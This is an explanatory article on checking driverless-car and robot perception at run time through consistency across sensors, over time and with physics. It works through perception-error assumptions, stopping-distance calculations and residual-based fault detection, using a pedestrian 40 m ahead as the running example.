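# Checking machine perception at run time by consistency across sensors, over time and with physics

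## What it means to check perception without ground truth

Perception is the part of a robot or driverless car that turns sensor measurements into a description of the surroundings. Planning software then chooses a path and speed from that description alone, so if the description leaves out a pedestrian, the software plans as if the pedestrian weren't there.

A developer can find such an error afterwards by having people mark every road user in the recording by hand and comparing the marks with the software's output. The car cannot do this while it is moving, because it has no access to the ground truth, meaning the actual state of the scene. It can instead run consistency checks, which compare perception outputs with each other, with earlier outputs, or with known constraints such as how fast a person can move. Similarly, if two thermometers in the same room read 12 °C and 25 °C, you can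 tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature. If both read 25 °C, they are probably right, but a nearby radiator could be warming both.

### From sensor readings to a list of objects

For example, suppose a car with a front camera, a lidar and a front radar is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a straight road, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 40 m ahead. At constant speed, the car would reach the pedestrian in about 2.7 s. If the software outputs a new description of the scene every 0.1 s, the car travels 1.5 m between descriptions, and the software produces about 26 of them before impact.

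The sensors measure different things. The camera records brightness and colour for each pixel but no distances. The lidar sends out laser pulses, times their reflections and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. The radar works similarly with radio waves. It shows shapes in less detail, but the frequency shift of the echo gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes.

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes how Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, processes each sensor's data in a separate channel, or path from raw data to output. For the camera, a neural network predicts the class of each obstacle and its rough geometry from a single image. A second step takes a template for that class and adjusts a 3D box until its projection lines up with the image. Because the templates differ in size, a wrong class can also produce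 a wrong distance. For the lidar, another network finds obstacles in the point cloud. The radar has a built-in detector, and Apollo only converts its detections into common coordinates. A fusion step then combines the three sets of detections into one.

Perception outputs an object list, in which each entry holds a 3D box, a class such as car or pedestrian, a confidence score and, where available, a velocity. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) treats this list as the interface between perception and planning. Checking the list is convenient because it requires no knowledge of how the networks work inside.

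An object list has no entries for empty road. Hoss (2023) points out in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* that absence is only implicit in the list, so testers cannot count the cases in which the software correctly output nothing. The list also depends on a confidence threshold, below which developers discard every candidate. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) arrived at a threshold of 0.695 for a detector they trained to find runways in images from a landing aircraft. With that threshold, a pedestrian whom the network scored at 0.6 would be missing from the list, just like one it had not detected at all.

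### Why a good test score does not settle the current frame

Developers evaluate a detector on a test set of recorded data in which people, or a better perception system, have labelled the real objects. An algorithm pairs each detection with a labelled object if the two are close enough. A common measure of closeness is intersection over union, the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Most applications require at least 0.5, but Dario and colleagues required 0.7 for their runways. Paired detections count as true positives, unpaired detections as false positives, and unpaired labelled objects as false negatives.

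These counts are less reliable than they look. Hoss describes a case where the software detects only the rear end of a truck. The rear end is what matters to the car behind, and the software has placed it correctly, but the detected box may overlap the labelled box too little for the test to pair them. The test then records both a false positive and a false negative. Conversely, a detection can be paired with its label and still be dangerous because its velocity is wrong. The labels may also contain mistakes.

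But suppose the counts are right, and the detector found 99 of every 100 labelled pedestrians. That rate describes the test set as a whole, so we cannot tell from it whether the detector has missed the pedestrian 40 m ahead. It is also doubtful whether the rate still applies on the road. Developers usually split one dataset into training and test data, whereas a robot meets weather, lighting and objects that neither part contains. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, conclude that test performance does not predict run-time performance in any meaningful way. That may be too strong for a shuttle that drives the same two streets every day, but even the shuttle cannot compute an up-to-date rate, because nobody labels its data as it comes in.

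### Four ways the list can be wrong

| Error | In the example | Also called |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom object | The list contains a pedestrian at 40 m, but the lane is empty | Ghost object, false positive |
| Missed object | The pedestrian is there, but the list has no entry | False negative |
| Wrong position | The list places the pedestrian at 46 m, or on the pavement | Misposition |
| Wrong class | The list contains a cyclist instead of a pedestrian | Misclassification |

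Antonante and colleagues group phantom and missed objects under "misdetection", and they count a position as wrong if it is off by more than 2.5 m. A car at 15 m/s covers that distance along the road in a sixth of a second, but a sideways error of 2.5 m is enough to place a pedestrian who is in the middle of a normal lane outside it. Hoss and colleagues use a wider category, errors of state, which includes velocity as well as position. A car makes a state error if it perceives the pedestrian in the right place but walking in the wrong direction.

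Missed objects are the hardest of the four to catch because, unlike phantoms, they leave no entry whose size, speed and history a check can examine. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on monitoring lidar detectors, calls a miss a silent failure because planning gets no explicit indication that anything is absent.

How much a perception error matters depends on the situation. Antonante and colleagues compare badly misjudging the position of a car on the far side of a divided highway with failing to detect a pedestrian in front of the vehicle. Only the second error is likely to cause a disaster. A useful check therefore needs a perception-error assumption, a statement of how wrong perception can be before the safety argument for the rest of the car no longer holds.

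Any of the four errors can come from broken equipment, such as a camera with dead pixels, but they can also occur when every component is working. A neural network can run without any software or hardware error and still fail to detect a pedestrian. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network whose training data had no class for dogs, so any label the network outputs will be wrong.

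The car industry has separate standards for these problems. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions of electric and electronic systems, while ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, which means hazards from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. A conventional self-test confirms that the camera responds and the program is running, but it would not catch a failure like the one with the dog. Engineers also cannot test the network's output against a full specification, because the closest thing to one for learned perception is the training set. Antonante and colleagues use "fault" for both broken equipment and wrong predictions. This suits consistency checks, because a check on the object list responds to a wrong entry in the same way whatever caused it.

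### Redundancy, time and physics

Consistency checks are one kind of run-time monitor, a component that runs alongside a perception system and raises an alert when the system's output may be unreliable. Rahman and colleagues sort these monitors into three families: those that learn from past successes and failures, those that search for inconsistencies, and those that estimate uncertainty. The uncertainty family includes monitors that use the network's own confidence score and out-of-distribution detectors, which test whether the current input resembles the training data. Ferreira and colleagues instead sort monitors by where they attach. Some are part of the network; others are separate and read its inputs, internal activations, outputs or the data of other sensors. Consistency checks mostly use outputs and data from other sensors. Confidence scores can mislead because networks often output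 wrong results with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detectors can also mislead because, as Dario and colleagues stress, a network may succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. Consistency checks test the output more directly, but engineers have to design them for each application using expert knowledge of it. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, find that no single monitor covers all the risks.

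Redundant sensors can provide the evidence for a consistency check. If the camera channel reports a pedestrian at 40 m and the lidar channel reports nothing there, at least one channel is wrong, provided both sensors cover that spot and have a clear line of sight to it.

Comparing lists over time can also reveal an error, even with only one sensor. The pedestrian is on one list but missing from the next, 0.1 s later. Nobody can walk out of a traffic lane that quickly, so one of the two lists is wrong.

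A physics check can test the car's estimate of its own motion. Software can align two successive lidar scans to work out how far the car moved between them. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the scans are 0.1 s apart, the result should be about 1.5 m. A result of 6 m would imply a speed of 60 m/s, and no car can accelerate from 15 to 60 m/s in 0.1 s. Antonante and colleagues include a test of this type, which compares the estimated movement with a limit from the vehicle's dynamics.

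All of this evidence has gaps. Camera and lidar may both miss the pedestrian, in which case comparing them reveals nothing. Comparing object lists over time doesn't reveal a pedestrian who was never on any list, and physical limits don't rule out a phantom of ordinary size that stands still. Ferreira and colleagues add that comparison with another sensor works mainly for tasks with a geometric component. A lidar can help confirm that something is standing at 40 m, but it is of little use for checking the colour of a traffic light.

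### What a pass or a fail can mean

A check passes if the outputs agree within its tolerance and fails if they do not. Both results can mislead.

A false alarm occurs when a check fails although perception is within its assumed error. Suppose the planner can handle position errors of up to 2 m. The camera channel puts the pedestrian at 41 m and the lidar channel at 39.8 m, both within 2 m of the true position. A check that allows the channels to differ by at most 1 m raises a false alarm. An undetected fault is a perception fault that occurs while the check passes. If both channels miss the pedestrian, the check passes because their object lists are both empty.

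A wider tolerance reduces false alarms but lets more faults through. A safety system cannot simply accept the false alarms, because the car has to react to each one. At ten lists a second, a check that wrongly fails one list in a thousand raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Ferreira and colleagues note that the usual reactions carry their own risks, because emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway and handing control to a human driver is hazardous when the situation needs a fast response. The car here is 2.7 seconds from the pedestrian, so it needs a fast response.

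In work on detectors, "false positive" means a phantom object, one that is reported but not there, while in work on monitors it usually means a false alarm, in which the monitor rejects a valid input. When a monitor correctly flags a missed pedestrian, the miss is a false negative for the detector and the flag is a true positive for the monitor.

Even a correct alarm may not show what went wrong. Antonante and colleagues therefore separate fault detection from fault identification. They represent the state of the system as a row with one entry for each possible fault, which is 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it is not. Detection means deciding whether the row contains any 1s, while identification, the harder problem, means finding all of them.

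A failed consistency check can reveal a fault without identifying which channel is wrong. Suppose the camera channel reports a pedestrian at 40 m and the lidar channel does not. Either the camera channel has produced a phantom or the lidar channel has missed a person, and the failed check fits both explanations equally well. The vehicle should drive on in the first case and brake in the second. If the radar also reports an object at 40 m, a miss by the lidar channel becomes more likely, provided that camera and radar have not both produced the same phantom. This reasoning becomes hard to do by hand with more channels and more kinds of fault, so engineers can organise it in a diagnostic graph, which links possible faults to the tests relevant to them.

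A cautious designer could skip identifying the faulty component and have the car brake at every disagreement. That would protect the pedestrian in this case, but the car would also brake for every phantom object. The disagreement alone would not show engineers which component to repair or let crash investigators trace the error to its source.

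## Stating the perception-error assumption to be checked

Engineers can often prove how a planner and a set of brakes will behave, because the planner is code and the brakes follow known mechanics, but not how a neural network that finds pedestrians will behave, because it has no full specification. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets them prove what they can and state separately what they need from the rest. Each component gets a contract, which consists of an assumption about what it receives and a guarantee about what it delivers if that assumption holds. If the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of the others, the contracts can be combined into a claim about the whole car.

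In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) set a contract for each part of an automatic emergency brake. Perception must output the distance to the car in front to within a given error. The controller must brake fully whenever that distance falls below a danger threshold, and full braking must reduce the speed by a given amount. They proved the controller's contract in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and assumed that the brakes meet theirs with a probability of at least 99%. For perception, they had a proof only for conditions in which the makers of the radar and the laser sensor guarantee their accuracy. Two accurate sensors are enough because the system takes the median of three. For all other conditions, such as rain, they relied on tests.

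The perception-error assumption is what the proof requires of perception. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, propose checking assumptions about a component's environment while the system runs, because engineers cannot settle them until they know what that environment is. But a check helps only if it bears on the assumption that the proof uses. For example, if the planner brakes the same way for pedestrians and cyclists, a test that catches confusion between the two adds nothing to a proof about stopping distance.

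### Perception contracts

How much error is too much depends on what the controller does with it. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, therefore define a perception contract as a relation between true values and estimates. It contains only pairs for which the controller, acting on the estimate, still keeps the vehicle safe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the contract as a function M, which gives the set of acceptable outputs for each true state x. M has to meet two conditions:

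- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every environment e under consideration.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

Here h is perception, e stands for conditions such as light and rain, g is the controller, and f gives the vehicle's next state. R is an invariant, a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves if perception is perfect. Conformance means perception always produces an acceptable output. Correctness means no acceptable output can make the controller take the vehicle out of R. If both hold, a vehicle that starts in R stays there. Engineers can prove correctness from the controller and a model of the vehicle, but they can only test conformance.

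Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such sets for a vehicle that follows its lane using LaneNet, a neural network that finds lane markings. Perception estimates the vehicle's distance from the lane centre and its heading. Their method divides the possible states into cells, and in each cell it accepts any output z that satisfies

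‖z − (A z* + b)‖ ≤ r

where z* is the true value. A and b come from a regression on LaneNet's outputs, so they absorb its systematic bias. The radius r comes from the controller. An optimiser searches for the closest output that would make the controller break the safety requirement, and the method sets r just below that distance.

In some cells, more than 90% of LaneNet's outputs were acceptable, but very few were acceptable near the centre of the lane, where the vehicle is safest. The requirement did not allow the vehicle's tracking error to grow, and a vehicle that is already centred can hardly reduce that error, so almost any perception error violates the requirement. When Astorga and colleagues relaxed the requirement near the centre, the number of cells in which every training image was acceptable rose from 22 to 30 out of 40. A needlessly strict safety requirement therefore makes the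 perception assumption too strict, and a check built on that assumption would raise alarms over harmless errors.

A more basic obstacle to using these contracts at run time is that they refer to the true state. Astorga and colleagues suggest monitoring them in special environments where extra sensors measure the true state. Miao and colleagues instead take an output y, estimate the set of all true states that could have produced it, M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}, and have the vehicle act on the riskiest state in that set. This kept the vehicle safe in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had previously ended in safety violations, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average.

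For example, if the position error is at most 1 m and the list places the pedestrian at 41 m, the true distance is between 40 and 42 m, and the car should plan for 40 m. This calculation assumes the 1 m limit without testing it. If the error is really 3 m, the interval is wrong, and nothing in the calculation shows it.

### How long the car can miss the pedestrian

The car in the running example is travelling at 15 m/s, 40 m from the pedestrian. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 0.5 s to start braking once the pedestrian is on the object list. It covers 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 m during the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 m while braking, so it needs 26.25 m to stop.

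Suppose also that the list may place the pedestrian up to 1 m too far away. The planner has to keep that metre in reserve, which leaves 40 − 26.25 − 1 = 12.75 m. The car covers this in 0.85 s, so that is how long perception can miss the pedestrian. In general, the longest tolerable miss is

T = (d − v·t − v²/2a − ε) / v

where d is the distance at which the pedestrian should first appear on the list, v the speed, t the delay, a the braking rate and ε the position error.

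At ten lists a second, 0.85 s allows for 8 missed frames. If the pedestrian is absent from the first 8 lists, the ninth arrives after 0.8 s, when the car is 28 m away, slightly more than the 27.25 m it needs including the reserve. If the ninth list also misses the pedestrian, the tenth arrives when the car is 26.5 m away, which is too late.

These numbers change quickly with the conditions. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², the allowance falls from 8 frames to 2. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the car needs 43.3 m to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian even with perfect perception. The calculation also assumes that the sensors can detect a pedestrian at 40 m. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) turns this into a speed limit: the stopping distance must not exceed the distance at which the system guarantees detection, since an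 obstacle could always be just beyond it. With guaranteed detection at 40 m and the same 1 m reserve, the car could drive at up to 18.8 m/s on a dry road, but with no allowance for missed frames.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, did a similar calculation for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). In the worst case, the car loses sight of the vehicle while braking and accelerates instead. An interruption of 0.48 s, or 5 frames, is then enough to cause a crash. However, their tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object only after 9 consecutive misses, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times. A tracker would not protect the pedestrian in this way, because it cannot track someone the detector has never found.

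The pedestrian calculation produced two assumptions, one about position and one about missed frames. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) recommends this kind of split because a single monitor for everything a proof assumes is hard to build. Designers can look for smaller assumptions that they know how to monitor and that together imply the full one. For perception error, these smaller assumptions take five main forms. A designer has to know what a check of each one would need to observe before asking how far a passed check can confirm it.

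### Bounded position error

The simplest assumption is that every real object on the list is close to where the list places it:

|p̂ − p| ≤ ε

where p̂ is the listed position, p the true position and ε is 1 m in the example. For stopping in time, only one direction matters. If the list places the pedestrian too near, the car brakes early, but if it places the pedestrian too far away, the car brakes late. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) describes a car that brakes fully once the estimated distance falls below a threshold c. If the car needs a true distance b to stop, perception can overestimate the distance by at most c − b. With a threshold of 27.25 m and a stopping distance of 26.25 m, this gives the same 1 m. Sideways error needs its own bound.

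A direct test of this assumption would measure the distance between p̂ and p. Because p is unavailable, a check has to use a substitute, such as the distance between the positions from the camera and lidar channels.

The bound does not cover an object missing from the list, because such an object has no p̂. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) likewise notes that a controller can tolerate bounded disturbances in the state without tolerating failed detections.

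### Bounded duration of a miss

Let m be 1 in a frame where a real object in the car's path is missing from the list, and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that no miss lasts longer than N frames:

m₁ + m₂ + … + m₍N+1₎ ≤ N for any N + 1 consecutive frames

In the example N is 8, so at least one of any nine consecutive lists has to contain the pedestrian. This condition is enough only if the car keeps braking once it has started. If the car releases the brakes whenever the pedestrian disappears from the list, the designer also has to limit the total number of misses, as Salay and colleagues do with their 14 frames, which need not be consecutive.

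*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) gives a reason to limit the duration of misses and not just their frequency. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, the length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect on collisions than the overall share of frames with a detection. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports one such long gap, in which a detector missed a real vehicle almost directly in the car's path for about 16 s.

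A check would have to observe how long an object has been present without appearing on the list. This is easy if the object has been on the list before, because the software can store the time of the last detection. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026), the perception contract for a warehouse robot limits how old the robot's observations of people can be, and the tests always give the controller the oldest observation the contract allows. If the robot has never detected a person, there is no last observation, so a check needs other evidence, for example from a second sensor. *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, requires at least one lidar point in every cell of a grid in front of the car, so missing data counts as a failure instead of as an empty road.

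### No phantom in the path

This assumption runs in the opposite direction, from the list to the world. For every listed object ô in the car's path there has to be a real object o nearby:

for every ô in the path, there is an o with |ô − o| ≤ ε

Proving that the car will not brake sharply in front of following traffic requires an assumption about phantoms, which are objects that perception reports but that are not there. Proving that the car will reach its destination requires one too. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* mentions that phantoms could trap a vehicle in an endless sequence of braking and reversing. A proof that the car will not hit the pedestrian does not need the assumption, because a car that brakes for a phantom still stops in time.

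A phantom can also do harm without triggering an emergency stop. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* describes one that a tracker kept for 19 s about 25 m ahead of a car driving at around 8 m/s. Avoiding it required braking of only 0.2 to 1.6 m/s² in any one frame, but the need to brake persisted.

Designers can weaken the assumption by having the planner ignore an object until it has appeared on, say, three lists in a row. Phantoms that last one or two frames then become harmless. However, this also delays the response to real objects by 0.2 s, which reduces the allowance for missing the pedestrian from 8 frames to 6.

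What a check would have to observe is whether anything solid occupies the place where the list reports an object.

### An error rate

No detector meets the previous assumptions without exception, so a designer may assume only that violations are rare:

P(error) ≤ q

The designer has to say what counts as one error and over what period. Salay and colleagues started with single frames. The lidar detector they tested missed a car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they used upper bounds of 6.7% and 11%. They then calculated the chance of at least 14 misses during an approach of 55 frames, which came to about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 for crowded ones. Crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of the combined figure, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because an upper bound based on only 67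 frames is very loose.

The calculation treats misses in different frames as independent, which is doubtful. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) also assumes independence when it models the number of frames until the first detection. If a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in each frame and the frames are independent, it will miss only one pedestrian in a billion for nine frames in a row. But if one pedestrian in a thousand wears something that the network never recognises, the true figure is at least one in a thousand.

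*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) avoids this problem by counting whole runs. A run fails if, at any moment, the space the robot treats as free contains real obstacles, and the method bounds the share of environments in which this happens. Frames within a run can then depend on each other in any way, but new environments must still come from the same distribution as the calibration environments.

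The acceptable error rate can come from a comparison with human drivers. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates that, in highway driving, the rate of severe misses must be below 10⁻⁴ for the car to match the human record on severe accidents. Checking any such rate would require counting errors over many frames or runs, since a single frame can neither confirm nor refute it.

### A full error distribution

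The most detailed assumption gives the probability of every possible output, given the true scene and, if errors persist, the previous output:

P(ŝₜ | sₜ, ŝₜ₋₁)

Suppose, for example, that the detector misses the pedestrian with a probability of 10% if the pedestrian was on the previous list, and 60% otherwise. In the long run, it misses the pedestrian in 20% of frames. The chance that any given nine consecutive frames are all misses is 0.2 × 0.6⁸, or about 1 in 300. For a detector with the same 20% miss rate but misses that are independent from frame to frame, the chance is 0.2⁹, or about 1 in 2 million. An error rate alone would not distinguish the two detectors.

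With a full distribution of perception errors, engineers can simulate the rest of the system and calculate how often it fails. They can also start from an acceptable collision risk and search for all the combinations of perception performance that meet it, as *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) does for aircraft collision avoidance. The perception models in that study led to more near-collisions than the real networks did, so the resulting requirements are conservative.

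A check would have to measure how often errors of each size and duration occur in each condition the model covers. This takes far more data than testing a single bound, and the error distribution may change when the vehicle moves to a new place. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore treats the model as provisional. It builds the model from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from it, and validates that guarantee offline for the environment where the system will operate.

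## Turning redundancy into residuals

Long before learned perception, aircraft designers also had to find errors without knowing the true values. A flight computer, for example, has no true speed to compare its speed sensor with. Designers used analytical redundancy, meaning known relations between measurements. If a relation holds whenever everything works, engineers can rearrange it into a residual, a quantity that should be near zero. A large residual indicates a fault.

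*A Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (Chow, 1980) calls relations between sensor readings taken at the same moment direct redundancy, and relations between readings taken at different moments temporal redundancy. Three sensors that measure the distance to the same pedestrian have direct redundancy. So do four accelerometers pointing in different directions, because three numbers describe any acceleration in space and the fourth reading has to be consistent with them. A speed sensor and an accelerometer have temporal redundancy, because the current speed should equal the speed a moment ago plus the change due to acceleration since then.

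*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides fault detection into computing residuals and deciding from them whether a fault is present. The decision needs a threshold, but a fault that does not affect the residual cannot be detected at any threshold.

### Three range readings of one pedestrian

Suppose the camera, lidar and radar channels each report the distance to the pedestrian 40 m ahead. Classical fault detection writes the readings as

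z = Hx + v + f

Here z is the column of readings, x is the true distance, v is ordinary noise and f is the fault, which is zero if all channels are healthy. H describes how each reading depends on x. Every channel measures x directly, so H is a column of three ones.

The car does not know x, so it computes the estimate x̂ that minimises the squared differences ‖z − Hx̂‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives Hᵀ(z − Hx̂) = 0, and therefore

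x̂ = H†z, with H† = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ

With three ones in H, this is simply the average of the readings. The residual is the difference between the actual readings and the readings that x̂ predicts:

r = z − Hx̂ = (I − HH†)z

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out shows that (I − HH†)H = 0, so the term containing the true distance cancels:

r = (I − HH†)(v + f)

The residual therefore depends only on the errors, although the car computes it from the readings alone.

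If the radar channel wrongly reports 46 m and we ignore noise, the readings are (40, 40, 46), their average is 42, and the residual is (−2, −2, 4). The residual reveals the fault, but the fault has also moved the estimate by 2 m, which is more than the 1 m the planner keeps in reserve.

Next, suppose all three channels report 46 m. This could happen if a shared computer delays all the data by 0.4 s, because the car covers 6 m in that time. The average is 46 m and the residual is (0, 0, 0). A planner that starts to brake when the listed distance is 27.25 m would have only 21.25 m left, 5 m less than the car needs to stop.

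### Faults that leave no residual

The column space of H is the set of all readings Hc that the sensors could produce without noise or faults. In the example, it contains every triple of equal numbers. If a fault lies in this space, so that f = Hc for some c, the readings become

z = Hx + Hc + v = H(x + c) + v

Healthy sensors would give exactly these readings if the pedestrian were at x + c. The fault shifts the estimate by c and leaves the residual unchanged. No other formula could detect the fault from these readings, because they are the same in both cases.

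Many faults lie partly in the column space. The radar fault (0, 0, 6) is the sum of (2, 2, 2), which shifts the estimate, and (−2, −2, 4), which appears in the residual. A fault is most dangerous when the first part is large and the second is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

Adding sensors helps only if the same fault does not affect them too. A fourth range sensor would reveal the delay if its data took another route, but would also report 46 m if its data passed through the same computer.

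### Structured residuals

In the residual (−2, −2, 4), the largest entry belongs to the faulty radar. When the sensors differ in accuracy, though, the channel with the largest entry may not be the faulty one. Engineers then divide each reading by the standard deviation of its noise before computing the estimate, so that more accurate sensors get more weight.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 m for the camera, 0.1 m for the lidar and 0.5 m for the radar, and the lidar reports 46 m while the other two report 40 m. The lidar gets most of the weight, so the estimate is 45.7 m. The scaled residuals are −5.7 for the camera, 2.9 for the lidar and −11.4 for the radar, so the rule flags the healthy radar as faulty. Engineers can fix the rule by also dividing each scaled residual by its own expected spread.

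Structured residuals are another way to find the faulty channel. Engineers design each residual to be unaffected by one chosen fault, then check which residuals are non-zero. With three range readings, the differences between pairs work as structured residuals. For example, the difference between lidar and radar is unaffected by a fault in the camera channel. In every row below, the true distance is 40 m.

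| Camera, lidar, radar (m) | Lidar − radar | Camera − radar | Camera − lidar | Conclusion if at most one channel is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No fault |
| 40, 40, 46 | −6 | −6 | 0 | Radar is faulty |
| 40, 46, 46 | 0 | −6 | −6 | Camera is faulty (wrong) |
| 46, 46, 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No fault (wrong) |

Chow calls this logic generalized voting. Each component has to appear in at least one relation and be absent from at least one other. If a relation holds, all the components in it are cleared. The faulty component is the one common to all the violated relations. This works for different kinds of sensors, and even for actuators such as an engine, as long as known relations connect them.

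In the third row, lidar and radar share an error. The check correctly detects a fault but assigns it to the camera, the only channel that is right. The residuals would be identical if the pedestrian were at 46 m and only the camera were wrong. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the readings, such as how often lidar and radar fail together.

Deciding too early can also lead a system to identify the wrong component as faulty. In one of Chow's examples, a sensor fault violates one relation a time step before it violates another. A system that decides after the first violation would attribute the fault to the actuator, but with one more step of data it would identify the sensor.

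### Parity relations and observers

A parity relation is a combination of present and past measurements that equals zero when nothing is wrong. Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, derive such relations from a linear model of the system, in which the state x changes as x(k+1) = A x(k) and the sensors measure y(k) = C x(k). Engineers first subtract the effect of known inputs such as engine commands. They then stack the measurements from p + 1 successive moments into one column Y, which gives

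Y = O x, where O stacks C, CA, CA², …, CAᵖ

and x is the state at the first of these moments. Any row of numbers w with wO = 0 yields a parity relation, wY = 0. O plays the same role as H did for the three range readings, so faults in the column space of O again leave no trace.

The distance d to a pedestrian who stands still gives a simple parity relation. In the time T between two lists, the distance shrinks by T times the car's speed s:

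d(k) − d(k−1) + T s(k−1) = 0

At 15 m/s and ten lists a second, the lidar should report 40, 38.5, 37, 35.5 and 34 m. Suppose that it develops a constant offset of 6 m from the third list on and reports 40, 38.5, 43, 41.5 and 40 m instead. Chow describes three ways to compute a residual from a relation of this type, using an aircraft's velocity and acceleration as the example. Applied to the pedestrian, they give different results:

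| Method | Residual in lists 3, 4 and 5 (m) | Residual if the speed sensor is wrong by 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Parity residual: compare each reading with the one before | 6, 0, 0 | Stays at 0.1 m |
| Open-loop prediction: predict every reading from the first one and the speed | 6, 6, 6 | Grows by 0.1 m per list |
| Observer: predict as above, but correct the prediction by half the residual each time | 6, 3, 1.5 | Settles at 0.2 m |

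The parity residual responds to the lidar offset in only one list. After that, both readings in the comparison contain the same offset, so a check that misses the first response cannot detect it later. Open-loop prediction keeps the offset visible, but it also accumulates the speed sensor's noise, so engineers have to restart it from time to time. An observer avoids this build-up by continually correcting its prediction with new measurements, but these corrections also gradually bring the offset into the prediction. None of the three methods reveals an offset that is already present in the first list.

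A Kalman filter is an observer that sets the size of its corrections from the expected noise. Gustafsson's *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems* formally relates residuals from a Kalman filter to those from parity relations. Both methods use the same redundancy, so the choice between them depends mostly on how they handle noise and how long a fault stays visible.

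All three methods also assume that the pedestrian stands still. If the pedestrian walks towards the car at 1.5 m/s, the parity residual is −0.15 m in every list and the open-loop residual reaches −1.5 m after a second, although no sensor is faulty. The difference between the lidar and radar distances does not depend on how the pedestrian moves.

Chow met the same problem in aircraft. The relation between velocity and acceleration is exact, but aerodynamic forces are known only from measurements and can be rather inaccurate. He therefore recommends basing residuals on the relations that engineers know best. Chow and colleagues turn this advice into a calculation by listing a finite set of plausible models and searching for the combinations of measurements that stay closest to zero across all of them. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, then ranks these combinations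 from most to least robust. A low-ranked relation may still be worth keeping because it may be unusually sensitive to one particular fault.

### Residuals from neural-network outputs

Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, considers the theory for linear systems with fixed equations essentially complete. But no equation gives the correct output of a neural network that finds pedestrians, so engineers cannot predict that output and subtract it from the real one. They need relations between outputs, which have to come from knowledge of the scene or the sensors. Gustafsson also considers estimating the parity space from recorded data when no model is available. For a car, a relation estimated this way would be only as trustworthy as the recordings.

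In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) compute residuals from the outputs of a network that helps an aircraft land. The network predicts the pixel positions of the runway corners from a camera image. A solver then uses the corners' known positions on the ground to find the aircraft position and orientation from which they would appear closest to the predicted pixels. The residual is the remaining gap between the predicted pixels and the pixels where the corners should appear from that position and orientation. H describes how the pixels shift when the aircraft moves or turns slightly. Engineers can calculate it from the camera geometry without knowing how the network works internally.

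Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so the residual has only two independent components. This is enough to detect an error in one corner, but generally not to identify which one. If you leave out any corner, the remaining three give six coordinates for six unknowns and normally fit perfectly, so all four corners are equally suspect. If another instrument supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain, and three corners no longer fit automatically.

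An undetectable fault occurs here if the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions. The four predictions are perfectly consistent with each other, so the residual is zero, but the solver places the aircraft off to one side by the distance between the runways.

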